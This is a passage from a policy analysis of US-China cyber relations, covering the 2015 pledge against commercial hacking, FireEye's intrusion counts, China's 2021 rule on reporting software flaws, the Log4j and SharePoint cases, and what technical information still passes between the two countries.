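The American distinction between spying for national security and spying for commercial gain can look like another result of this inequality. Harold and colleagues concede that the distinction does not come from international law, and that it suits an economy in which the state and companies are separate better than it suits China's. One senior Chinese interviewee took the opposite view from the Americans and called spying for national security the less desirable kind. On this view, the United States has outlawed commercial spying, which it says it does not do, while still permitting spying for national security, which it does well.

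Export controls broaden the grievance. Some interviewees complained in 2015 that Washington treated technology transfers to China as suspect by default, and one asked it to stop keeping the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE out of the American market. Disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved when the presidents met eleven years later, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A Chinese official can reasonably ask why his government should help protect American networks while Washington tries to limit what Chinese companies can build. The American answer, that both countries gain from stopping a criminal, is most convincing for crimes that also hurt China.

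China's more specific objection to crisis lines is that they could encourage American patrols near its coast. Freeman and McFarland summarise this as "seatbelts for speeders", because drivers who feel safer may drive faster. American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast much more than Chinese ones operate near the American coast. If a telephone call can reliably settle a collision, patrols become less risky, and Washington may order more of them. After the balloon incident, Chinese sources close to the government told reporters that the American interest in hotlines was a way of normalising increasingly brazen behaviour, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

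Official statements follow the same reasoning. While Austin was defence secretary, the Chinese defence ministry told Washington to show "sincerity" about military communication and complained that American reconnaissance had increased, the South China Morning Post reported. The foreign ministry had also used the word "sincerity" in 2014 when it suspended the working group. After military talks in Hawaii in 2026, the Chinese armed forces again condemned "close-in reconnaissance", according to China Daily (2026). They want the Americans to stop the flights, and a better procedure for handling accidents would not achieve that.

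Two Chinese scholars whom Freeman and McFarland cite attribute the reluctance to China's weaker military position. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly balanced, but China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing prioritises its ability to retaliate and a high level of secrecy over reassuring others. The same reasoning could apply to incident reports, since a detailed account of a break-in reveals to a stronger rival where the victim's defences failed.

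The objection is weaker for ordinary requests for help. A line for discussing intrusions might make it safer for the NSA to break into Chinese networks, because officials could calm things down afterwards, but a request to disconnect a ransomware gang's server would not. Also, not all Chinese experts dislike crisis lines. Zhang Tuosheng, whom CSIS cites, argues that the lack of crisis management frameworks makes military conflict more likely.

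### What Chinese experts said they wanted

The RAND researchers spoke to officials, serving and retired military officers, think-tank experts and academics. Many were angry about the previous year's indictments. One said that the United States should kneel and ask forgiveness, as the German chancellor Willy Brandt had done, and several asked whether Washington could withdraw the charges. A few also objected to Obama's new sanctions order. They insisted that formal talks could not resume while the five officers were under indictment.

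Some of them also suggested that Washington and Beijing could get around this by setting up a new dialogue under another name, in a different forum, and leaving the charges in place. Four months later the two presidents did something very similar when they agreed to the high-level dialogue on cybercrime while the officers remained under indictment. Beijing dropped its condition once its leaders wanted an agreement, as one would expect under the political explanation.

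The researchers also asked what China would want in return for accepting limits on commercial espionage. Almost none of the respondents could name anything substantial. Some wanted the United States to trust China more or to stop criticising it. Others mentioned American funding for tools that get round censorship, or American influence over the bodies that run the internet. Despite the Snowden disclosures, the respondents showed little interest in trading Chinese restraint for less American spying.

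Harold and colleagues concluded that China mainly wanted the subject of cyber to go away. One interviewee put it among Washington's top five concerns about the relationship and doubted that it was in Beijing's top ten. This difference in priority may explain a neglected channel better than hostility does. If cyber talks serve mostly to calm the Americans, Beijing loses little by suspending them and has little reason to restart them when the Americans stop asking.

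The interviewees did favour practical cooperation. They called for more information sharing, more contact between the two countries' CERTs, and closer work between the FBI and the Chinese police on crimes with victims in the other country. Two senior people proposed a permanent working group, which might even examine hacking accusations and reach a joint judgement. The interviewees expressed these views to foreign visitors over a few weeks in 2015, and none of them could commit the government. But their views suggest that Chinese specialists saw some value in sharing, which counts against the strongest versions of the spying view.

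### Whether information follows relations

If politics is the main obstacle, the two countries should share more when relations are good and less when they are bad, whatever the information contains. A request about a ransomware gang's server would have failed in September 2022, soon after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but should succeed in late 2026. Under the spying view, the request should succeed in both cases.

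Cooperation against drug trafficking fits the political prediction well. China suspended it in August 2022 and agreed to resume it when Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. At about the same time, the United States removed a Chinese police laboratory from an export blacklist, as China had sought. By July 2026 the Chinese police were reporting joint drug cases. A tip about a drug shipment was no more dangerous to share in 2022 than in 2024, so neither spying nor attribution explains the suspension.

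Military contacts were also largely frozen for about a year after Pelosi's visit, and Xi rejected an American offer to restore them, according to Wang's *‘Substantive’ talks between US, Chinese militaries must resume, Pentagon official says*. The presidents agreed to resume them at the same 2023 meeting, but Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, did not speak to the Chinese commander responsible for the South China Sea until September 2024. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes months of delay before the call.

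During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), describes an annual meeting about practical measures. The Chinese defence ministry's spokesman said the officers had discussed how to carry out the two presidents' consensus, according to Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). The Chinese navy used almost the same terms for maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Chinese officers evidently want to show that their leaders have authorised the contact.

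The memorandum itself has moved more slowly. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that disagreements inside the American administration were holding up talks on it in mid-November. The negotiators hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a signing since the presidents met there. Only eight weeks separated the two summits, a short time for such a document, and the 2008 agreement took years. Still, the delay suggests that bureaucracy in Washington can hold up what both presidents have approved.

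Even if China signed an agreement, it might not answer in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland found that Beijing often negotiates new channels after a confrontation, as part of repairing relations, and then rarely uses them in the next one. In 2014, the year of the indictments, the two militaries agreed on two memorandums about avoiding accidents, but China still did not answer Austin's call in 2023.

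The autumn of 2020 is harder to explain on the political view, because the two militaries still talked while relations were terrible. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes relations as "in free fall" by the following January. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) reports that Beijing had come to suspect the United States might attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the defence line to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Days before the American election, the two militaries also held the first meeting of their crisis communications group, according to The Star's *China-US tension* (2020).

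China took that call because it badly wanted the information. The Chinese system often takes days to respond, but it responded when the country's leaders were frightened. A cyber warning might get through in a year of poor relations for the same reason, if it concerned a danger to China.

Arguments for the political view can also be circular. Semafor noted in May 2024 that military dialogue was growing despite more friction over other matters. A supporter of the view could answer that relations must have been good enough, since the presidents had agreed to the dialogue. But if open channels are the evidence that relations are good, the prediction that bad relations close channels can never fail. A fair test needs a separate measure of relations, such as recent summits, sanctions or military incidents.

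By most such measures, relations in late 2026 are warmer than they have been for years, despite the quarrel over chips. Police and military contacts have grown, and the presidents agreed in September to set up a line for AI incidents. Yet there is no public sign that the 2015 cyber dialogue has resumed. The two police forces may be quietly exchanging requests about criminal servers, but if they are not, poor relations can no longer be the reason. A supporter of the political explanation could say that leaders have to reopen each channel by name and have not yet reopened this one. The RAND interviews make that plausible, since Beijing never gave the subject much priority. If so, a channel can lapse through lack of interest even while the two presidents are on good terms.

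## Whether the 2015 pledge reduced Chinese hacking of companies

Neither government could inspect the other's hacking units to check whether it was keeping the theft pledge. But security companies could examine the networks of the victims who hired them, so there is more public evidence about the pledge than about the rest of the 2015 agreement. These companies found far fewer Chinese break-ins after the pledge than in 2013, but most of the drop came before the two presidents made the pledge.

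### What FireEye counted

Most claims about the pledge's effect go back to one study, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company that owned Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it identified 262 compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in American organisations' networks and 80 were elsewhere.

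FireEye's chart shows how many compromises were active each month, but without the exact numbers, so others have estimated them. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) put the peak at just over 70 in September 2013. In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) estimated the numbers for later months by eye.

| Month | Active compromises (approximate) | Source of the estimate |
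|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| December 2014 | 35 | Chua |
| August 2015 | 15 | Chua |
| September 2015 (the pledge) | 10 | MIT Technology Review and Chua |
| May 2016 | 3 | Chua |

The monthly figures add up to far more than 262, so FireEye must have counted a long intrusion again in every month it lasted. A lower monthly figure could therefore mean that hackers broke in less often or that victims removed them sooner. The figures for the last few months are probably too low, because FireEye could not count intrusions that nobody had found before it published in June 2016.

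The hacking continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 suspected Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three groups got into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. FireEye described ten such cases and did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of them, though some intruders had packed files as if to send them out. Because the pledge forbids theft but not break-ins, a Chinese official could say that none of the ten cases violated it. But intruders who put this much effort into getting in usually intend to take something.

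FireEye relied on its investigations for clients, its monitoring service and data from its products. It acknowledged that its view of each region depended on where its customers were, but thought the overall picture was reasonable. Such a sample can show a trend if the customers stay broadly similar and the company gets no worse at detecting intruders, but it can't show the total amount of Chinese hacking, because it leaves out companies that hired a competitor or never noticed the intruder. If hackers had moved from well-protected corporations to small suppliers that could not afford FireEye, the count would have fallen even if they stole just as much.

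Security companies have a reason to exaggerate hacking, but FireEye reported a decline that was bad for its business. In August 2016 it announced it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and MIT Technology Review reported that executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity. The directors of the NSA and the CIA also said that year that they were seeing less Chinese hacking. CrowdStrike, a competitor, had reported within weeks of the pledge that Chinese intrusions were continuing, but by December 2016, according to Chua, its technology chief agreed with President Obama that Chinese commercial espionage was "reduced but not eliminated".

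A State Department report quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks ‘Ongoing’* acknowledged the drop in FireEye's figures but warned that Chinese espionage against American companies was continuing. FireEye had also found that the espionage continued, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

### A decline that began too early

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By the estimates in the table, about nine-tenths of the drop between the 2013 peak and May 2016 came before Obama and Xi met. Just before Xi's visit, FireEye saw a further dip, which Beijing may have ordered to avoid bad publicity. Daniel McWhorter, the company's chief intelligence strategist, told MIT Technology Review that China could accept the agreement because it had already changed direction.

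The pledge could still have sped up a decline it did not start. To test this, Chua compared the nine months before the pledge with the nine months that began with it. Active compromises fell from 35 to 15 in the first period (57%) and from 10 to 3 in the second (70%). They also varied less from month to month after the pledge. He concluded that the pledge had sped up and steadied the decline.

These numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If compromises had kept falling at the earlier rate, there would have been about four in May 2016, and Chua estimates three. The supposed acceleration therefore amounts to about one intrusion. He could easily have misread the chart by that much, or FireEye could have missed an intrusion that nobody had discovered yet. The steadiness is also partly due to the count already being close to zero, which leaves it little room to vary.

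Chua also used Hackmageddon, a website that logs reported cyberattacks worldwide. The average number of attacks it logged per month rose by 16% from 2014 to 2015 but by only 4% the following year. This slowdown is consistent with a Chinese cutback, but the totals don't separate Chinese attacks from others, and Chua considered global figures an unreliable measure of the agreement's effect.

The pledge may have kept Chinese hacking from rising again once Washington stopped threatening sanctions, an effect that no count of incidents could detect. China also made similar promises to Britain, Australia and the G20 group of large economies, so returning to the old level would have meant breaking its word to many governments. Christopher Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, argued that the agreement set an expectation that others could measure China's behaviour against, and that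 the United States gave up nothing to get it.

### Indictments, Xi's reforms or better hiding

Of the American measures, the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 fits the timing best, because the decline began within weeks or months. John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, described its mix of charges, sanctions and diplomacy as a "giant 'No trespassing' sign". Obama signed the sanctions order only in April 2015, too late to start the decline, but the threat of sanctions may have contributed to the dip before Xi's visit.

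Others give Xi most of the credit. He had been campaigning against corruption since 2013, and some army hackers seem to have been selling their services. According to the 2014 indictment, a state-owned company hired the indicted officers' unit to build a "secret" database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it was trying to modernise its army and reduce corruption. He thought the end of commercial hacking was a small loss for China but a huge one for particular companies and army units.

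Xi also reorganised the armed forces to bring their hackers under tighter control. He created the new force that took over cyber operations on 31 December 2015, so the reorganisation can explain the low numbers of 2016 better than the drop in 2014. However, units may have become more careful before then if they expected the reform.

The American and Chinese explanations can both be right. Goldsmith (2016), a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the agreement, suggested in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* that American accusations helped Xi by exposing what his subordinates were doing. He saw this as closer to cooperation than coercion, and cited Carlin's remark that some Chinese officials may not have known what others were doing until the United States named them.

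This would explain how fairly mild penalties could have had such a large effect. It also implies that hacking for the state's own priorities would have continued, because a leader who wants to stop officers from moonlighting has no reason to stop thefts he ordered himself. The semiconductor break-ins of 2016 are consistent with that, though FireEye did not say who ordered them.

FireEye found no coordinated shift across the groups, though a single order from Beijing should have changed them all at about the same time. One group kept using the same tools to attack chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another apparently stopped breaking into American organisations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye thought the 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, whom the state probably directed to different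 degrees.

Some of the hacking may have moved to other countries. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a report by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. Such a move would have benefited American companies, but it would not mean that China had accepted a rule against stealing.

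Chinese hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would produce the same chart. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a research organisation, told MIT Technology Review that China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. Earlier hackers who wanted a solar panel's design might also have taken the price list, which made them look like commercial thieves. A hacker who takes only the design is harder to notice and harder to accuse of breaking the pledge.

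Chua doubted that the hackers had improved much. His main example was APT3, which Symantec calls Buckeye. In 2016 the group was still using old flaws and a familiar remote-access tool, which he took as a sign of stagnation. But that year it was also using its version of DoublePulsar, which Symantec revealed only after Chua had written this. The group had seemed to stagnate because nobody had yet found its best work. This makes the low count of 2016 less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that Buckeye was secretly stealing from American companies, since the early victims Symantec described were outside the United States.

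### Accusations that China broke the pledge

In spring 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused China of continuing to steal from American companies, after an investigation under Section 301, a trade law that lets the president impose tariffs in response to unfair practices. President Trump adopted the finding in a March 2018 memorandum (Federal Register, 2018), which stated that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions into, and theft from" American companies' networks. He said the stolen information served China's economic development and also its military modernisation, though theft for military purposes would not break the pledge.

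The USTR's evidence of a breach was thin. Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, reported that the USTR cited only one specific example from after 2015, the 2017 indictment of a Chinese technology company. Painter said the findings did not clearly show that China had violated the agreement, and Lewis said most people thought it was holding. The State Department said it was monitoring China's conduct but cited no specific violation. The USTR was making a case for tariffs, which gave it a reason to interpret the evidence harshly.

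American officials took a firmer position later that year. In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative said Chinese cyber theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

The NSA's Rob Joyce believed China was breaking the pledge with fewer attacks, which makes sense if it was stealing less often but choosing better targets. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) had described something similar in September 2018, when it and partners in the United States and Germany reviewed China's promises to those two countries and Australia. The review relied on public reports and on interviews with officials and security companies. Its summary, The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), says China was not keeping the promises. Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* quotes the review as finding China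 "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" in all three cases.

According to Segal, much of the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, and the hackers had become more skilled and more selective. This could reconcile the evidence from 2016 with the accusations of 2018. The army's hackers, who were easy to catch, may have cut back while the ministry's stealthier ones took over some of their work. In that case, FireEye's chart would show the army's decline fairly well but would be a poor measure of the ministry's hacking.

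Segal also argues that economic harm is a better measure than the number of attacks. A group that steals one valuable design instead of fifty price lists lowers the number of attacks but may do more damage. But estimates of the harm are much rougher than the counts. The Strategist cites an American commission that in 2013 put the total theft of intellectual property at $300 billion a year and China's share at 50–80%. That is $150 billion to $240 billion, a range so wide that a large reduction could go undetected.

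In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, alleging that they belonged to a hacking group called APT10 and worked with the Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. One such intrusion could expose dozens of client businesses, which would make a count of break-ins especially misleading. American officials said the hacking violated China's 2015 commitment, and Beijing denied the charges.

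China had responded in the same way a month earlier, when Australian newspapers reported a surge in Chinese theft of Australian companies' secrets. Foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang called that report "without foundation in fact" and said the accusers had ulterior motives, according to GPS Daily's *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets*.

### What "knowingly" and "commercial advantage" cover

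Even if both governments agreed that a Chinese hacker had stolen from an American company, they could disagree about whether China had broken the pledge. Suppose the intruder at Lakeshore Power had copied the designs of its breaker controls. A Chinese manufacturer could use them to build a competing product, which would be commercial theft. If the Chinese army used them to plan a power cut instead, that would be far more alarming but would not break the pledge. To prove a breach, American investigators would have to trace the designs to the manufacturer and show that they were stolen to help it compete.

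FireEye wrote that cases like the navigation software, which could be used for military or commercial purposes, are hard to classify without seeing how the thief uses the data. Its analysts could see files being copied inside a victim's network, but not who opened them in China.

The investigators would also have to show that the Chinese government conducted the theft or knowingly supported it. Painter told Mitchell that the 2017 indictment would be a real concern if the Trump administration could establish state action, rather than action by people merely "associated" with the government. A ministry contractor who steals designs for his own profit falls between these two cases, because his employer may not have known about the theft or may have deliberately avoided finding out.

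*Careful what you wish for* (2018), a paper from the American research institute CNAS, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the pledge's terms. It suggested that the word "knowingly" in the pledge may have encouraged China to hack in ways that were easier to deny. If so, the pledge may have made the remaining thefts harder to trace to the state and added to the dispute over attribution.

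The two governments might not have reached an agreement without that wording, since Beijing had rejected the American distinction between commercial and security espionage only the year before. But the loose terms also made the promise easier to keep. If Beijing had already cut back its hacking and could explain away what continued, it gave up little by promising to stop.

### The record to 2026

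Most of the targets named in the most prominent American accusation of summer 2026 were government bodies, which the pledge does not protect. In August, an FBI affidavit alleged Chinese hacking operations dating back to 2018 against targets including the Senate, NASA and hospitals (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More*). The Justice Department said that a Chinese firm ran two platforms used in the hacking, and that its clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and its military (CNA, 2026, *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*).

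The Justice Department corrected its announcement two days later. It had first listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the hackers' victims. In the revised version, it called them targets and said that the hackers had breached only some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). Before the correction, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian rejected the charge, said that the announcement lacked evidence, and accused the United States of preparing attacks on Chinese infrastructure (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

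No public count like FireEye's appears to cover the years since 2016, so outsiders can't tell whether China steals more or less from companies now than it did in 2015. ASPI's *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, a later study, examined public records of spying on businesses. Those records include only cases that someone discovered and chose to disclose, and a company whose designs were stolen may prefer not to report the theft.

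All these counts and accusations concern the theft pledge. They can't show whether China kept the assistance clause, because a victim's network contains no record of whether the Chinese police answered the FBI. China could have stopped all commercial theft while ignoring every American request, or helped to catch criminals while the Ministry of State Security kept stealing designs.

Keeping the pledge also required less trust than answering requests for help. Xi could restrain his hackers for his own reasons without telling Washington anything. To answer a request, his officials would have had to hand over a server's records or disconnect it, and so reveal something to a rival or accept part of its account. Chua, who judged the agreement more favourably than most, gives only a few details of such help. The two governments had set up a contact point and a designated email address, and had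 cooperated to take down "some botnets and fake websites" (botnets are networks of hijacked computers).

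## What technical information still crosses

Neither government has published how often it answers the other's requests, but some technical information crosses without any official deciding to send it. A researcher in Shanghai can email an American software maker about a flaw, and a utility in Ohio can look up server addresses that a Chinese agency has posted online. These exceptions help test the three explanations. If spying is the main obstacle, details of unfixed flaws should stay in the country where they were found. If disputed blame is the main obstacle, those details should cross freely as long as nobody is accused. If politics is the main obstacle, very little information of any kind should cross when relations are bad.

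### Flaw reports from Chinese researchers

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council study, cites earlier research showing that Chinese researchers are a significant source of the world's flaw reports. Much of this work depends on a few people. Lawfare reported that when Yuki Chen moved from one Chinese team to another in 2020, Microsoft received far fewer reports from the old team and far more from the new one, and 62% of the new team's reports were his. A drop in reports from one company may therefore mean only that a researcher has changed jobs.

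Both governments have reduced the flow of technical information. In 2017 China's police ministry stopped researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where competitors win prizes for breaking into widely used products. The head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, said that year that flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Researchers competed at home instead, at events such as the Tianfu Cup. By 2023, according to Lawfare, that contest's targets had shifted from Western products towards Chinese ones, so American makers had less to learn from it. *China's Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (2024) describes the head of i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussing whether his firm could get flaws from the Tianfu Cup.

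The American measure was the Entity List, which restricts what US companies may export to the foreign firms on it. Cary and Del Rosso cite a finding that Chinese firms reported significantly fewer flaws after they were listed. The US government wanted to keep technology from these firms, but it also lost some of the free testing they had been doing on American software.

### China's 2021 reporting rule

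Since September 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Cary and Del Rosso think the duty also covers flaws in products that a company only uses. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of American officials and industry experts, describes a narrower duty, covering only a company's own products and the outside components built into them.

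The rule also restricts what researchers may publish. They may not describe a flaw before a fix exists unless the maker and the ministry agree, and they may not publish code that demonstrates an attack. During "major national events" they need police consent to disclose a flaw publicly. Some of this is similar to ordinary practice, since software makers everywhere ask researchers to wait for a fix. The board also found that the rule does not appear to stop anyone from reporting a flaw to the maker.

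Cary and Del Rosso used public documents to trace where the reports go. The ministry must pass them to the police and to CNCERT, China's national CERT. Through its database, CNCERT shares information about flaws with technical partners, including the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau, a known army contractor, and a university centre that works on "attack and defense".

Suppose the American company that makes Lakeshore Power's remote-access gateway also sells it in China, and a researcher in Ohio emails the company about the flaw on a Monday. The company must tell the Chinese ministry by Wednesday. The company may need another week to write a fix, since makers took about nine days on average in 2018 and 2019, according to figures that Cary and Del Rosso cite. During that week, Chinese intelligence could learn how to break into every gateway of that model, while Lakeshore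 would not know anything was wrong.

The research shows that this route is open but does not trace a particular flaw along it to an attack. The best evidence of misuse comes from an older database run by the Ministry of State Security. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the ministry published severe flaws late so that its hackers could use them first. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that 151 companies now give this database at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical, but they calculated these totals from the quotas that member companies must meet, not from actual reports. Microsoft noticed Chinese groups using more zero-days after the 2021 rule and called the rule a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for Congress, states outright that the ministry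 exploits flaws submitted to the government.

Beijing can defend the rule as a way to protect Chinese networks. If security companies can read the reports, they can write detection rules before a fix exists, and Cary and Del Rosso accept that this would give Chinese defenders an advantage over American ones. But they could not confirm that the companies have this access, and some of their evidence suggests that the ministry keeps much of the information to itself. CNCERT published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. One foreign company that obeyed the rule said it never received reports of flaws that others had found in its products. American agencies also keep some flaws secret, as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process allows, but they cannot force companies to report flaws to them.

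### The Log4j case

The first well-known test of the rule came within three months. Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. A flaw in Log4j let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to log a specially written line of text. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company emailed a description of the flaw, with a working demonstration, to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j.

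Apache's volunteers write their code in public, so anyone could see them working on a fix from 29 November. On 9 December the Alibaba engineer warned them that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, where a Chinese security firm had posted about it. Apache released the fix the next day. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second. One American government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

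Alibaba reported the flaw to the Chinese ministry on 13 December, according to the Chinese government. That was 19 days after it told Apache and, if the rule applied, 17 days after the deadline. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud as a threat intelligence partner for six months. In its notice, quoted in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, the ministry said the company had not reported the flaw "in a timely manner". Experts cited in Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* called the suspension a warning to other technology companies.

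The Cyber Safety Review Board asked the Chinese government about the episode and received a partial answer. On 7 July 2022 an attaché at the Chinese embassy read a statement from the ministry that gave the date of Alibaba's report. It also called the company's work in finding the flaw and telling the software's maker "worthy of recognition". The statement did not mention a penalty, and the attaché would not take further questions, so the board could not confirm why the ministry had acted.

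The praise and the suspension can both be sincere, because the ministry may have approved of Alibaba telling Apache and objected only to being told so late. A Chinese official could add that an American foundation knew about a flaw in Chinese networks two weeks before the Chinese government did, which few governments would like. The board worried that the next engineer to find a flaw might hesitate to tell the software's maker at all. It also worried that the ministry would learn of flaws early enough to exploit them, although it found no evidence that state hackers from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea had used this one before 9 December.

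The spying view does not easily explain this case, because a Chinese company sent Americans full details of an unfixed flaw while relations were poor. But Alibaba had reasons to share the details that a government would not have had. It wanted the flaw fixed, and only Apache could fix the original code.

### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Information also goes from the United States to China through Microsoft's Active Protections Program. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases fixes, so their products can block attacks as soon as the flaws become public. At least a dozen members were Chinese, and they used to receive the details at least 24 hours early, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025).

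In May 2025 a researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin by breaking into SharePoint, a Microsoft program for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft released a fix on 8 July, but hackers had started attacking SharePoint the day before, and the first fix did not stop them. They broke into more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the agency that designs American nuclear weapons. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) blamed two groups that the company considers Chinese state hackers. It also named a third group that used the flaws to spread ransomware, which Microsoft believed with moderate confidence was based in China. The Chinese government denied involvement.

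The attacks began only hours after some members of the programme had received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, so people suspected a leak from the programme. But the hackers could also have found the flaws themselves, or heard about them after the Berlin contest. Microsoft investigated and said only that there were "multiple working theories". Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025) reported that the company had "evidently" found leaks, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

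Microsoft has publicly confirmed one leak by a Chinese member. In 2012 it removed Hangzhou DPTech from the programme for breaking its confidentiality agreement (Microsoft, *MAPP Update*, 2012). In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign.

In July 2025, Microsoft restricted the programme for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members now get a general written description instead of code that demonstrates an attack, and not until the fix comes out. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details and that countries should deal with cybersecurity together through dialogue.

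China's reporting rule explains the new policy better than it explains the suspected leak. The rule allows 48 hours to report, so a member that received the details 24 hours before the fix came out could have waited until a day after the fix to tell the ministry. If a Chinese member did leak the SharePoint flaws within hours, it acted much faster than the rule requires, perhaps because someone in the government had asked it to or because an employee passed the details on privately.

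Microsoft's decision still fits the spying view well. Microsoft withheld the demonstration code and the head start, the parts most useful to an attacker, but kept sending the description. In the threshold model, this reduced the harm from sharing by more than it reduced the benefit.

Political pressure probably also contributed. Microsoft had kept its other Chinese members after the 2012 leak and the 2021 suspicions. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, told Bloomberg that the company probably felt pushed by "unprecedented attention" to China's cyber operations. Senators were also demanding information about Microsoft's China-based engineers, who had been supporting the Defense Department's cloud systems, ProPublica reported.

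### Databases and advisories that anyone can read

Information about a flaw crosses easily once it has been published. Nearly 300 organisations can give a flaw an official number, which automatically adds it to the National Vulnerability Database, an American government catalogue open to everyone. CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security each run a public catalogue too, but outsiders learn little from the security ministry's, because every entry Cary and Del Rosso could trace matched something already public elsewhere. The industry ministry's newer database publishes nothing, and only Chinese citizens with a Chinese telephone number can log in. So China probably gets more from American catalogues than the United States gets from Chinese ones.

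Both sides also publish details of particular attacks. Microsoft's SharePoint post, published about two weeks after the first attempts, listed 19 file fingerprints and five server addresses. A bank in Shanghai could have searched its own logs for them the same day.

In January 2025 CNCERT published a similar report on an alleged American intrusion at a Chinese energy technology company. According to Global Times (2025), the attackers got in through two flaws in Microsoft Exchange, hid malicious programs in the email server's memory, and took over more than 30 of the company's devices. Huanqiu (2025), a Chinese news site, reported that CNCERT included some of the attackers' server addresses and said it wanted to help other countries detect such attacks. But the attacks it counted had ended 15 months earlier, and the attackers had almost never reused an address, so foreign defenders could learn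 very little from the addresses, though they could learn something from the methods.

Chinese investigators read the American advisories, as their use of the Volt Typhoon file fingerprints showed. So technical details can cross even in a document that accuses the reader's government, and the two sides don't have to agree on the accusation.

### CERTs and the suspension of Huawei

National CERTs do much of their work privately, so outsiders know less about it. In 2022 CNCERT had partnerships with 275 organisations in 82 countries and regions, according to China Daily's *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* (2022). The same article reports that when attacks during the Covid-19 pandemic used more than 500 servers in many countries, CNCERT asked the CERTs there for help and they cooperated.

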